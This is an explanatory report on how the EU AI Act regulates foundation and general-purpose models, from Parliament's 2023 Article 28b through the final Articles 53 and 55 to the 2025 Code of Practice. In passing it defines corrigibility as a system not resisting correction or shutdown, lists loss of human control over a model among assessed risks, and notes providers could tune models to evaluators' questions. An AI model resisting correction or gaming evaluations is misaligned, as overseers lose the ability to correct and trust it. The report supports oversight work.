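# European Parliament lawmakers' case for binding, enforceable rules on foundation models

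## Article 28b: the duties Parliament voted for in June 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places legal duties on companies that build large, adaptable models like those behind ChatGPT. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have pressed for such duties since 2023. They argue that a company's own promises are not enough, and that a public authority should be able to check these models, demand changes, restrict them and fine their makers. Parliament first voted for a text based on this argument on 14 June 2023. The core of that text was a new Article 28b.

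Parliament's vote in June 2023 set its opening position but did not make law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws of this kind. Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, can each amend the proposal, which becomes law only when both approve the same text. They usually work out that text with the Commission in closed negotiations called trilogues.

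In Parliament, a rapporteur leads the work on each proposal, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow it. The AI Act's co-rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe. Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was a shadow rapporteur.

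The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and credit scoring, and left most of the rest alone. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because the same model can draft a poem or rank job applicants, and its maker may never learn which. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this problem hard to ignore, but EU governments had nearly finished their own position by then. In Euradio's *Plénière au Parlement* (2023), a radio interview given just after the vote, Benifei explained that the governments had not dealt with transparency for generative AI because they finalised their position in December, before the subject had become so prominent.

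### The letter of April 2023

In the open letter *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (Tudorache, Benifei, Voss and colleagues, 2023), twelve MEPs working on the Act wrote that it currently covered particular high-risk uses and that they were now determined to add "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models". The twelve came from five political groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists.

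Shortly before, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI. The twelve lawmakers shared some of its concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", and they did not back the pause. They wanted rules, and they wanted the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the US president, Joe Biden, to convene a world summit. They also asked AI companies to be more open with regulators and to give assurance that they would keep control of what they were building.

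All this committed only twelve people, not Parliament, but the argument for regulating the model's maker was already appearing in legal drafts. The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft dated 14 April, justified special obligations by citing the downstream operator's "lack of control" over development and the resulting "power imbalance". Parliament kept both phrases in the text it adopted two months later.

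### What a provider had to do

The text Parliament voted for in June 2023 lists 771 amendments to the Commission's proposal. The Official Journal printed it as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Amendment 168 defines a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Amendment 399 is Article 28b. It applied to the provider, the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market. The provider had to comply before release, whether it offered the model on its own, inside a product, as an online service or under a free and open-source licence.

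Under the broadest duty, a provider had to identify the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law. It had to reduce those risks before and throughout development, and demonstrate through design, testing and analysis that it had done so. It also had to document any risks it could not remove.

A provider could use only datasets subject to "appropriate" governance, which meant examining whether the sources were suitable, checking for bias and mitigating it.

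The next duty required the model to achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a model produces what it does. Corrigibility is a term from AI safety research, where it usually means that a system does not resist when people correct it, change it or switch it off. Parliament used the word in Article 28b and once more in the explanatory part of the text, but did not define it in either place. A company could have read it in this demanding sense, or as little more than an ability to fix faults after release. The difference matters a good deal for a model that can act on its own, but the text left the question to later technical standards.

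Parliament mentioned independent experts in both the risk duty and the duty on performance and safety, but only as an example of a suitable method ("such as"). It did not require an outside audit. Its reason, given in recital 60h (recitals explain an EU law but are not binding by themselves), was that expertise in formally assessing such models was lacking and methods for third-party auditing were still under development. Providers would therefore mostly test their own models, through evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

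The remaining general duties were more administrative:

- Energy: use applicable standards to cut energy, resource use and waste, once such standards existed, and build models so that their consumption can be measured and logged.
- Documentation: write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for downstream providers, the companies that build their own systems on the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years.
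- Quality management: set up an internal system to ensure and record compliance, with some freedom to experiment in how to do it.
- Registration: enter the model in a public EU database, with its data sources, capabilities and limits, remaining risks, computing power, training time, benchmark results and the outcome of internal and external tests.

Providers of models used for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, had three further duties. They had to meet the Act's transparency rules, so that people know when they are dealing with AI. They also had to train the model with adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), a guide to testing such applications, says these duties would probably apply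 to most foundation models in practice. This is plausible, since most of them generate content.

Article 28b qualifies almost every duty with a word like "appropriate" or "adequate", and it sets no numerical threshold for models to meet. Providers would have had to take account of the state of the art, including technical standards that did not yet exist. The duties would have been binding from the start, but their strictness would have depended on those standards and on the authorities applying them.

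### Enforcement, fines and the question of training

Each member state was to name one national supervisory authority. Under amended Article 63, these authorities would apply the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which governs checks on products already on sale, to AI systems "and foundation models". They could demand corrections, restrict a product's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

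The enforcement provisions were drafted unevenly. The clause on unannounced inspections covered high-risk AI systems, and the detailed procedure for correction and withdrawal, which set a limit of fifteen working days, covered AI systems. Neither named foundation models, so an authority acting against a model by itself would have had to rely on the general regulation.

The amended Article 71 named foundation models and set fines for breaching Article 28b at up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The percentage applied above €500 million in turnover, so a company with €50 billion in sales would have risked a fine of up to €1 billion. This was at the lower end of the scale for breaking the Act's duties. Using AI for a banned purpose carried fines of up to €40 million or 7%. Parliament had halved the ceiling for this general class of breaches,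 which the Commission had set at €20 million or 4%.

Parliament also wanted an AI Office in Brussels, an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The Office would monitor foundation models, hold regular talks with their developers about compliance, and coordinate joint investigations when a breach was widespread or likely to affect at least 45 million people. National authorities would keep the powers to investigate and impose fines.

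None of the enforcement articles allowed an authority to stop a training run. Authorities had powers only over what was on the market or in use, and a separate clause exempted the research, testing and development of an AI system before release from the Act, except for tests in real-world conditions. This is slightly hard to reconcile with a duty to reduce risks "throughout development". The duty probably meant that a provider had to be able to show at release that it had reduced risks during development, though no official could intervene before then.

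The European Parliament came closest to supervising training in its list of tasks for the AI Office. The Office was to issue guidelines on what counts as a "large training run", record and monitor known runs, and report every year on the development and spread of foundation models. This amounted to keeping a register, and companies would not have needed permission to start a run. The text did little to address dangers that arise inside a laboratory before a model is sold.

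### Why the model's maker?

Parliament set out its reasons for placing duties on the developers of foundation models in recitals 60e to 60h. One model can end up in countless other products (60e). The companies that build those products do not control how the model was developed and have less bargaining power than its developer, so sharing responsibility fairly requires the developer to have duties too (60g). A provider that offers its model as an online service should cooperate with its customers for as long as the service runs. The exceptions are when it hands over the model with extensive information about the data and development, or restricts the service so that customers can comply without its help (60f).

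Article 28b rests on the claim that some checks can be done only by the foundation model's developer. Suppose a ten-person firm buys online access to a model and builds a tool that sifts job applications. Recruitment was on Parliament's high-risk list, so the firm would itself have to manage risks, test the tool and provide for human oversight.

The firm can test for gender bias without help or access to the training data. It can copy several hundred CVs, changing only the first name from a man's to a woman's, and compare the scores. If the women's CVs score lower, it has found a bias that matters. The firm is also better placed than the model's maker to run this test, because it knows the jobs, the applicants and how recruiters will use the ranking.

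The firm cannot find out where the bias comes from, though. It does not know whether the training data were full of old hiring decisions, whether the maker checked for bias, or what the maker did about any it found. It can adjust its own tool or change supplier, but it cannot retrain the original model. If the maker changes the model behind the online service, the firm's earlier test results may no longer apply, and the firm may not hear of the change.

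So the claim is right about the suitability of the data, choices made during training and correction at the source, as long as the model is closed. It is wrong about how the model behaves in a particular job, which the firm has to test anyway. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* divides the work the same way, based on Parliament's draft. The model provider checks the model against the rules for foundation models, and the application provider checks it again for its specific use. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law journal article, defends a similar split on principle, with safety and transparency duties for those who train a model and risk management for those who adapt or deploy it.

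Contracts alone would not get the ten-person firm everything it needs, though Parliament did use them. Its Article 28 required a written agreement on the information, technical access and assistance that a supplier owes the maker of a high-risk system, and Article 28a released small companies from unfair terms that a stronger party had imposed on them. But a firm of ten is in no position to negotiate with a company the size of Google, and a contract cannot give it the results of a bias test that nobody ran. The missing test seems the better argument for a duty in law.

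The final Act kept much of this arrangement. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that suppliers must still agree in writing what they will provide to makers of high-risk systems. An organisation that deploys someone else's model does not normally control the training data or have to document it, according to *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a paper on automating compliance. It relies on what the model's provider supplies.

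The recruitment case gives less support to the broadest duty, which covers risks to democracy or the environment, because no single customer causes such harms or could test for them. The reason for placing this duty on the maker has to be that otherwise no one would be responsible for harms that build up across thousands of uses.

### Open source and small models

The best-organised objection came from developers who give their models away. Before the vote, LAION, a German non-profit that supports open AI research, sent MEPs *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. Its backers included the German AI Association (more than 400 companies), the European research network ELLIS, and well-known scientists such as Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The signatories said they favoured regulation but objected to rules designed for a company selling access to a closed model.

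They argued that open release improves safety because researchers and authorities can inspect the data and the model and find faults the developer missed. It also lets smaller European companies build without relying on a few large firms' products. But once a model is public, people with no formal relationship to the developer can modify it, and the developer cannot supervise them. "One size fits all" rules that treated every foundation model as high-risk could make open research impossible and entrench the large firms. LAION asked Parliament to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed services, and to make all requirements proportional to risk. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* made similar arguments about transparency and competition, though the company's business is building open models, so it had an obvious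 interest.

Parliament addressed some of this in the text. Recital 60g states that the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". The recital also excludes simpler pre-trained models made for a limited set of applications. Parliament also exempted ordinary open-source components from the Act in most cases.

Amendment 164 explicitly excluded foundation models from the open-source exemption, and Article 28b covered them whatever their licence. The reason is that a job applicant whom a biased model ranks too low is no better off because the model was free. However, Recital 12b said that putting open-source components on a public repository should not count as placing them on the market, and the duties in Article 28b began with placing on the market. A research group that only uploaded a model might therefore have argued that it had no duties. The article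 would probably have prevailed over the recital, but a small laboratory could not have been sure of that.

LAION also pointed out that if the data and the model are both public, outsiders can do many of the checks that only the company can do on a closed model. This weakens the case for regulating only the maker. But the ten-person recruitment firm certainly won't do these checks, and other outsiders may not either.

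Parliament's answer to the complaint about size was the weakest, because Article 28b had no size threshold. A university team with a modest language model for a minority language would have owed the same list of duties as the largest American laboratory if its model met the definition. "Appropriate" could mean less for a small model, and authorities had to consider a company's size when setting a fine. But evaluation, documentation and a quality management system carry fixed costs that are hardest on developers with the least money. However, some harms have little to do with size, and a small model can discriminate against job applicants as much as a large one can. Parliament could have measured scale using its definition of large training runs, but it used that definition only for monitoring. Negotiators later moved to duties that depended on a model's power.

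### The vote and the reasons given for it

Two committees approved the text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Tudorache called the Act "very likely the most important piece of legislation of this term", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The full Parliament approved the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

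Those figures are for the whole package, so they don't show how much support Article 28b had on its own. The open dispute that week was over police use of facial recognition, where the EPP tried and failed to win exceptions. In the debate covered by Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act'*, Tudorache claimed "a consensus within all the political groups" on generative AI. He was a rapporteur promoting his own text, but the five-party letter of April makes the claim believable. Voss's concern in the same debate was overlap with other EU laws, which he wanted the negotiators to find and remove to "avoid the same mistakes as with GDPR", the EU's data protection regulation.

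In the S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, Benifei called ChatGPT "a wake-up call for the potential risks and threats of artificial intelligence" and said Europe was ready to respond to existing and future risks. He told Euradio that people will take up AI if they can see that institutions are managing the risks, and that without rules on generated content it would become impossible to tell true from false. Tudorache's answer to whether this was the right moment to regulate was "resolutely yes", because of AI's "profound impact", as quoted in IDnext's *AI Act enters final phase of EU legislative process*. These are arguments for having a law on AI at all. The recitals are a better guide than the speeches to why the duties should fall on the model's maker.

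The first trilogue began that same evening. Benifei wanted to discuss applying the rules on foundation models early, before the 2024 European elections, and Agence Europe reported that he offered this as a personal opinion. He did not expect the governments to be the main difficulty on generative AI, since many supported Parliament's approach to transparency. But he told Euradio that the stakes were huge and that he could not exclude "a strong lobbying by various interests" that might change the governments' minds.

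## The 2023 negotiations: binding law or self-regulation

The change of mind that Benifei had feared came in November 2023. Until then the talks on foundation models had gone fairly well. At the trilogue of 24 October, Parliament's negotiators and the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, moved towards a "tiered approach", with some duties for every foundation model and stricter ones for the most powerful. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that this meant Parliament gave up its plan for one set of duties for all of them. The stricter tier would mainly have affected providers from outside Europe.

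The Spanish presidency put the idea into a draft on 5 November. Every provider would have to document what its model could and could not do, and show that it respected copyright. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic (large-scale) risks and accept audits. Open-source developers had asked for something similar. According to Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), the think tank had joined LAION, Hugging Face, GitHub and others in July to propose basic duties for all models and further duties for those that well-funded organisations deploy at scale.

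The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to define it in later rules, within 18 months of the Act taking effect. Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself, where it could vote on it.

The talks broke down on 9 November. At a meeting of the Council's technical committee on telecommunications, France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules on foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

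### The three governments' paper

Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper on 18 November. It called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards describing how a model works, what it can do and its limits. The developers' own best practices would determine what the cards contained. Developers would also publish intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

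A public body could draw up guidelines and check the model cards, but sanctions would follow only after systematic breaches of the code and a proper analysis of the failures, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

The governments argued mainly that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself, because the risks "lie in the application of AI systems". Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that this was necessary "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

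Their objection to untested rules was fair. Parliament had admitted in June that methods for auditing these models were still being developed, and requiring a model to pass a test does little if nobody knows which test to use. But anyone writing a code of conduct would have had the same problem. The lack of good tests is a reason to have rules that can change quickly, but it doesn't justify letting companies ignore them without penalty.

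The argument for regulating uses fits some harms, such as bias in a recruitment tool, better than others. Suppose a model gives competent help to people attacking hospital computers. The governments wanted legislation to focus on general-purpose systems and their uses, so they could answer that the law would still cover the chatbot through which an attacker reached the model. But hundreds of other companies may have built products on the same model. If one of them blocks such requests, the weakness remains in the other products until the model's maker fixes it.

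The governments did not quite follow their own principle, either. They accepted model cards, which describe a model rather than its use, and so accepted that the maker owed other people some information. They disagreed with Parliament about what an authority could do if the maker left the card incomplete.

### Protecting European developers

The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha feared that strict rules would leave them further behind their American and Chinese competitors. Aleph Alpha had just received funding commitments of $500 million. Taylor Wessing attributes the governments' change of position to pressure from such companies.

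The tiered approach should have met much of this concern, because its heavier duties would have fallen mostly on American firms. But The Decoder reports that the three governments worried that binding only the large providers could reduce trust in smaller European ones. This is possible, since a hospital or a bank may prefer a supplier that an authority supervises. However, it is a reason to supervise the small providers too, and it is hard to reconcile with their proposal, which included no initial penalties for anyone.

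On 23 November, DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Airbus, SAP, Apple and Google, backed the three governments in a letter that 32 European digital associations also signed. *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models* (Foo, 2023) quotes the letter's plea not to regulate new European firms "out of existence before they get a chance to scale". The signatories put the EU's share of the world's AI unicorns, start-ups worth at least $1 billion, at 3%. The AI Act did not yet apply to anyone, so the figure shows how weak Europe's position already was and is not evidence of what duties on models would do.

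They complained more concretely about overlap, saying the draft could clash with existing laws in sectors such as healthcare. A spokesperson for the medical equipment maker Siemens Healthineers called the industry "collateral damage". Voss had raised the general problem of overlapping laws in June.

Critics of the three governments answered that someone would have to bear the costs either way. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, argues that the proposal moved all compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of small firms and public agencies that use their models. This overstates the shift, because a firm building a high-risk tool would also have had costs under Parliament's text. But the argument holds for checks that only the model's maker can carry out.

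### Parliament's reply

On 15 November, three days before the governments circulated their paper, Benifei said that negotiators could perhaps unblock the talks by taking foundation models out of the text and leaving them to a future AI body and to implementing acts. But he added that "delegating is not the desired scenario", Agence Europe reported. An implementing act is a detailed rule that the Commission adopts after a law has passed, under the control of a committee of government representatives. Parliament cannot veto it. Delegating would have replaced duties that Parliament had already voted for with rules that others might write later.

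The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept two tiers but replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term in the final Act, and proposed using computing power to identify systemic risk at first. Providers would publish model cards, with codes of practice to guide them. The text contained nothing on sanctions. Feelings in Parliament were strong by then, and an anonymous official there told Euractiv that the three governments' paper was "a declaration of war".

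Parliament's negotiators, with Benifei and Tudorache as co-rapporteurs, set out their answer in a discussion paper later that week. Open Future quotes their view that an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems". They were willing to accept a code, however. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* gives their terms:

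- A code of conduct could exist alongside basic legal duties for all models, such as giving companies downstream the technical information they need to comply with the Act.
- Models with systemic risk would have binding rules on evaluation and testing, cybersecurity and environmental standards.
- The AI Office could examine a provider's technical documentation and evaluate the model itself.
- Negotiators could exclude models in basic research, and the criteria for sorting models could change as the technology did.

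This offer came from the negotiators, and the full Parliament did not vote on it. It conceded much, since Article 28b had required testing and risk reduction for every foundation model. The negotiators kept the requirement that an outside authority could check the most capable models and that the company could not refuse.

At a technical meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. On 8 December, however, the negotiators agreed on a law with two tiers of binding duties. Time pressure probably helped, because Spain's presidency was about to end and voters would elect a new Parliament in June 2024. The full Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

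The result was close to what Parliament's negotiators had offered in November, except that it left out the environmental standards. It also included the code the three governments wanted, but as a way of showing compliance with legal duties.

### Which models carry the heavier duties

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which place it in the systemic-risk tier. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion of these every second, would reach 10^25 in less than twelve days.

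During the trilogues, negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 floating-point operations, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the deal. The lowest would have covered models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power in the Act's final threshold.

Computing power is easy to estimate, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training, but it is a less reliable guide to danger. The same analysis notes that smaller models with more and better training data could already outperform larger ones, so a fixed threshold will miss more capable models as methods improve. To allow for this, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it, using criteria such as the number of users, scalability or access to tools, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models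 in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not present systemic risks.

The law therefore included a numerical threshold, as Parliament had wanted, and gave the Commission the power to revise it. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The same page gives 10^23 FLOP as the lower limit for a general-purpose model, provided the model can generate language. A university team's modest language model will usually fall below that limit, although Article 28b would have covered it.

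### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

*Article 53*, which the European Commission publishes online, sets four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to authorities on request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough about the model's capabilities and limits for them to comply with the Act. It must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use, unless the model poses systemic risk.

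Article 53 requires a provider to describe its tests but, unlike Article 28b, does not require it to look for bias in the training data. The ten-person recruitment firm can now expect better information from its supplier, but for ordinary models the final law does little to make the provider test for bias.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' "development, the placing on the market, or the use", according to RGPD's *Article 55*. They must also report serious incidents, take corrective measures, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

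A systemic risk has to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models and able to spread widely through the products built on them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* asks whether this definition leaves out familiar risks that smaller models share. It seems to, since bias in hiring can do serious damage without being specific to the most advanced models.

Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. A provider that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

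### What the Commission can demand

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Office can request documents, then seek access to models, and then require providers to take measures, with fines for non-compliance. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, if the panel gives good reasons.

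The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office is investigating systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code.

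In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what access evaluators can get. They may get the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because a company that knew which questions they asked could adjust the model to those questions.

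**Measures.** Under European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of action where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54 on representatives for providers outside the EU;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

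The clause on compliance oddly leaves out Article 55, so if a provider neglects its cybersecurity, the Commission seems to need an evaluation before it can request mitigation, though it could still fine the provider for the breach. The clause on restriction and withdrawal sets no condition of its own beyond necessity, which gives the Commission wide discretion and a company good reason to go to court. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

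*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Models still in training or testing

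These powers mostly begin when a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that a model in research, development or prototyping before release falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. No article lets the Commission stop a training run, and Parliament's June text did not allow that either.

Some duties do cover the period before release. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, so a provider that releases a model has to account for what it did during development. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The duty to notify can apply before training ends, because companies plan their computing power in advance.

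The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts even an unreleased model as on the market if its maker uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that ran its customer service on an unreleased model could therefore have duties under the Act. The Commission would find it much harder to apply those duties to a model that only the company's researchers were testing.

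The July 2026 rules add a power for the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider appears to have broken the Act. It isn't obvious how the Commission could make that finding about an unreleased model, since most of the duties depend on release. The power is probably most useful when a company is about to launch a model without having done the required assessment.

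### Article 28b and the final law

| Subject | Article 28b and related provisions, June 2023 | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and information for downstream providers | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open-source ones | Mostly survived |
| Public summary of training data | Copyrighted material in generative models | Training content of all general-purpose models | Survived, wider |
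| Testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity | All foundation models | Models with systemic risk | Narrowed |
| Large training runs | AI Office records and monitors them | Provider notifies the Commission at 10^25 FLOP | Narrowed |
| Checks on data suitability and bias | All foundation models | No general duty to carry them out | Dropped |
| Interpretability and corrigibility | "Appropriate" levels | No express requirement | Dropped |
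| Quality management and registration by the provider | All foundation models | No equivalent in Articles 53 or 55 | Dropped |
| Enforcement | National authorities, with an independent AI Office coordinating | The Commission, through its own AI Office | Replaced |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Raised |

Both texts apply whichever maximum is higher, the fixed sum or the percentage. For a provider with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, the calculation is:

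- June 2023 text: 2% of €20 billion is **€400 million**, which is more than €10 million.
- Final Act: 3% of €20 billion is **€600 million**, which is more than €15 million.

The difference is larger for a provider that misleads the authorities. The European Parliament had set a lower maximum for this, €5 million or 1% of turnover, so the same company would have risked €200 million instead of the full €600 million it risks under Article 101. Christoph gives a separate 1% limit for failures to supply information or access, but Article 101 sets a single maximum for all four kinds of breach.

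The Commission must show intent or negligence before it can impose a fine. Parliament's text treated these only as factors in setting the amount.

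## Objections to a weaker Code of Practice and later deadlines, 2025–2026

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind providers whether or not they sign the Code. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) describes the Code as non-binding guidance on how providers can meet those duties.

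Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signing does not prove that a company has complied, but the AI Office was always likely to use the Code to judge compliance with Article 55. Risks left out of the Code might therefore get little attention from anyone.

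Parliament set up a working group to follow these developments, co-chaired by Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reported that on 17 February 2025 Benifei told the internal market committee he still had "serious concerns" about the second draft, over the transparency of training data and what downstream providers could find out about it. The third draft did little to solve this problem, which the ten-person recruitment firm also has, because model providers would have to document their checks for bias in the data but would not have to show customers the documentation.

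### What the third draft made optional

The experts published their third draft on 11 March 2025. It named four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model would have to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- harmful manipulation.

The other risks went into a second list, which included major accidents, discrimination, child sexual abuse material, and risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) called this list "shockingly broad" in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Caroli had advised Benifei on the Act in Parliament.

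Earlier drafts had treated some of these risks as systemic. The table shows what happened to two of them. Its entries for the first three drafts are based on Meyer (2025), *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Threats to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Systemic risk | Large-scale disinformation is a systemic risk |
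| Second draft, December 2024 | Systemic risk | Large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, is a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On the second list | On the second list, though harmful manipulation stays compulsory |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Provider must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic | The same, with harmful manipulation always assessed |

"Optional" was a slightly loose description of the second list. In its detailed wording, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required a signatory to assess any other systemic risk that was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model, although the official summary described the risks on the list as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The preamble added that gaps in the Code did not release anyone from the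 duty to deal with systemic risks.

However, the provider would decide whether a risk passed that test, and it could save itself a good deal of work by deciding that it did not. It had to define levels of danger, including one it would treat as unacceptable, only for the four compulsory risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that outside assessors would check only the risks the provider had selected. They would not have to question a company's decision to leave out discrimination, for example.

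### The letter to Virkkunen

In late March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Five were sitting MEPs: Benifei, Voss, Svenja Hahn of Renew Europe, and Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens. Deirdre Clune (EPP) and Petar Vitanov (S&D) had been shadow rapporteurs but had since left Parliament. The eighth was Carme Artigas, Spain's former minister for digitalisation and AI, who had represented the Council in the final negotiations. Tudorache, the other co-rapporteur, is not on the published list of signatories.

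The signatories wrote as individuals, and Parliament did not vote on the letter. They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", and said this "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". Artigas's signature supported this claim about what both sides had intended, because it no longer came only from Parliament's side.

The signatories argued that risks to fundamental rights and democracy are systemic risks under the Act. They quoted its definition of systemic risk, which mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole. They also cited Article 1, which makes protecting fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law a purpose of the Act, and recital 110, which includes harmful bias, disinformation and effects on democratic processes among its examples. They wrote that if the providers of the most influential models adopted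 more extreme political positions, or made foreign interference or election manipulation easier, the consequences could "deeply disrupt Europe's economy and democracy".

**A code cannot narrow the law.** Parliament and the Council had agreed the text of the law, so the signatories thought it "dangerous, undemocratic" to reinterpret it through a code that neither had adopted. They cited Case C-355/10, which Parliament won against the Council at the EU's Court of Justice in 2012. Under a power to supplement the EU's border code, the Council had adopted rules on sea patrols, including when guards could stop and search ships and where they could take the people on board. The Court annulled those rules. It held that the legislature must settle the essential rules in the basic law and may not delegate them, and that the guards' powers involved political choices and interfered with people's rights.

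The comparison with the Code is imperfect. The Council's rules applied to border operations without anyone having to sign up, but the Code binds only companies that sign it, and Article 55 still applies to those companies in full. The judgment would matter more if the Commission approved the Code through an implementing act, which, as Marcelin and Apraxine note, would give it general validity throughout the EU. Even then, someone would first have to show that the Code was narrower than the Act.

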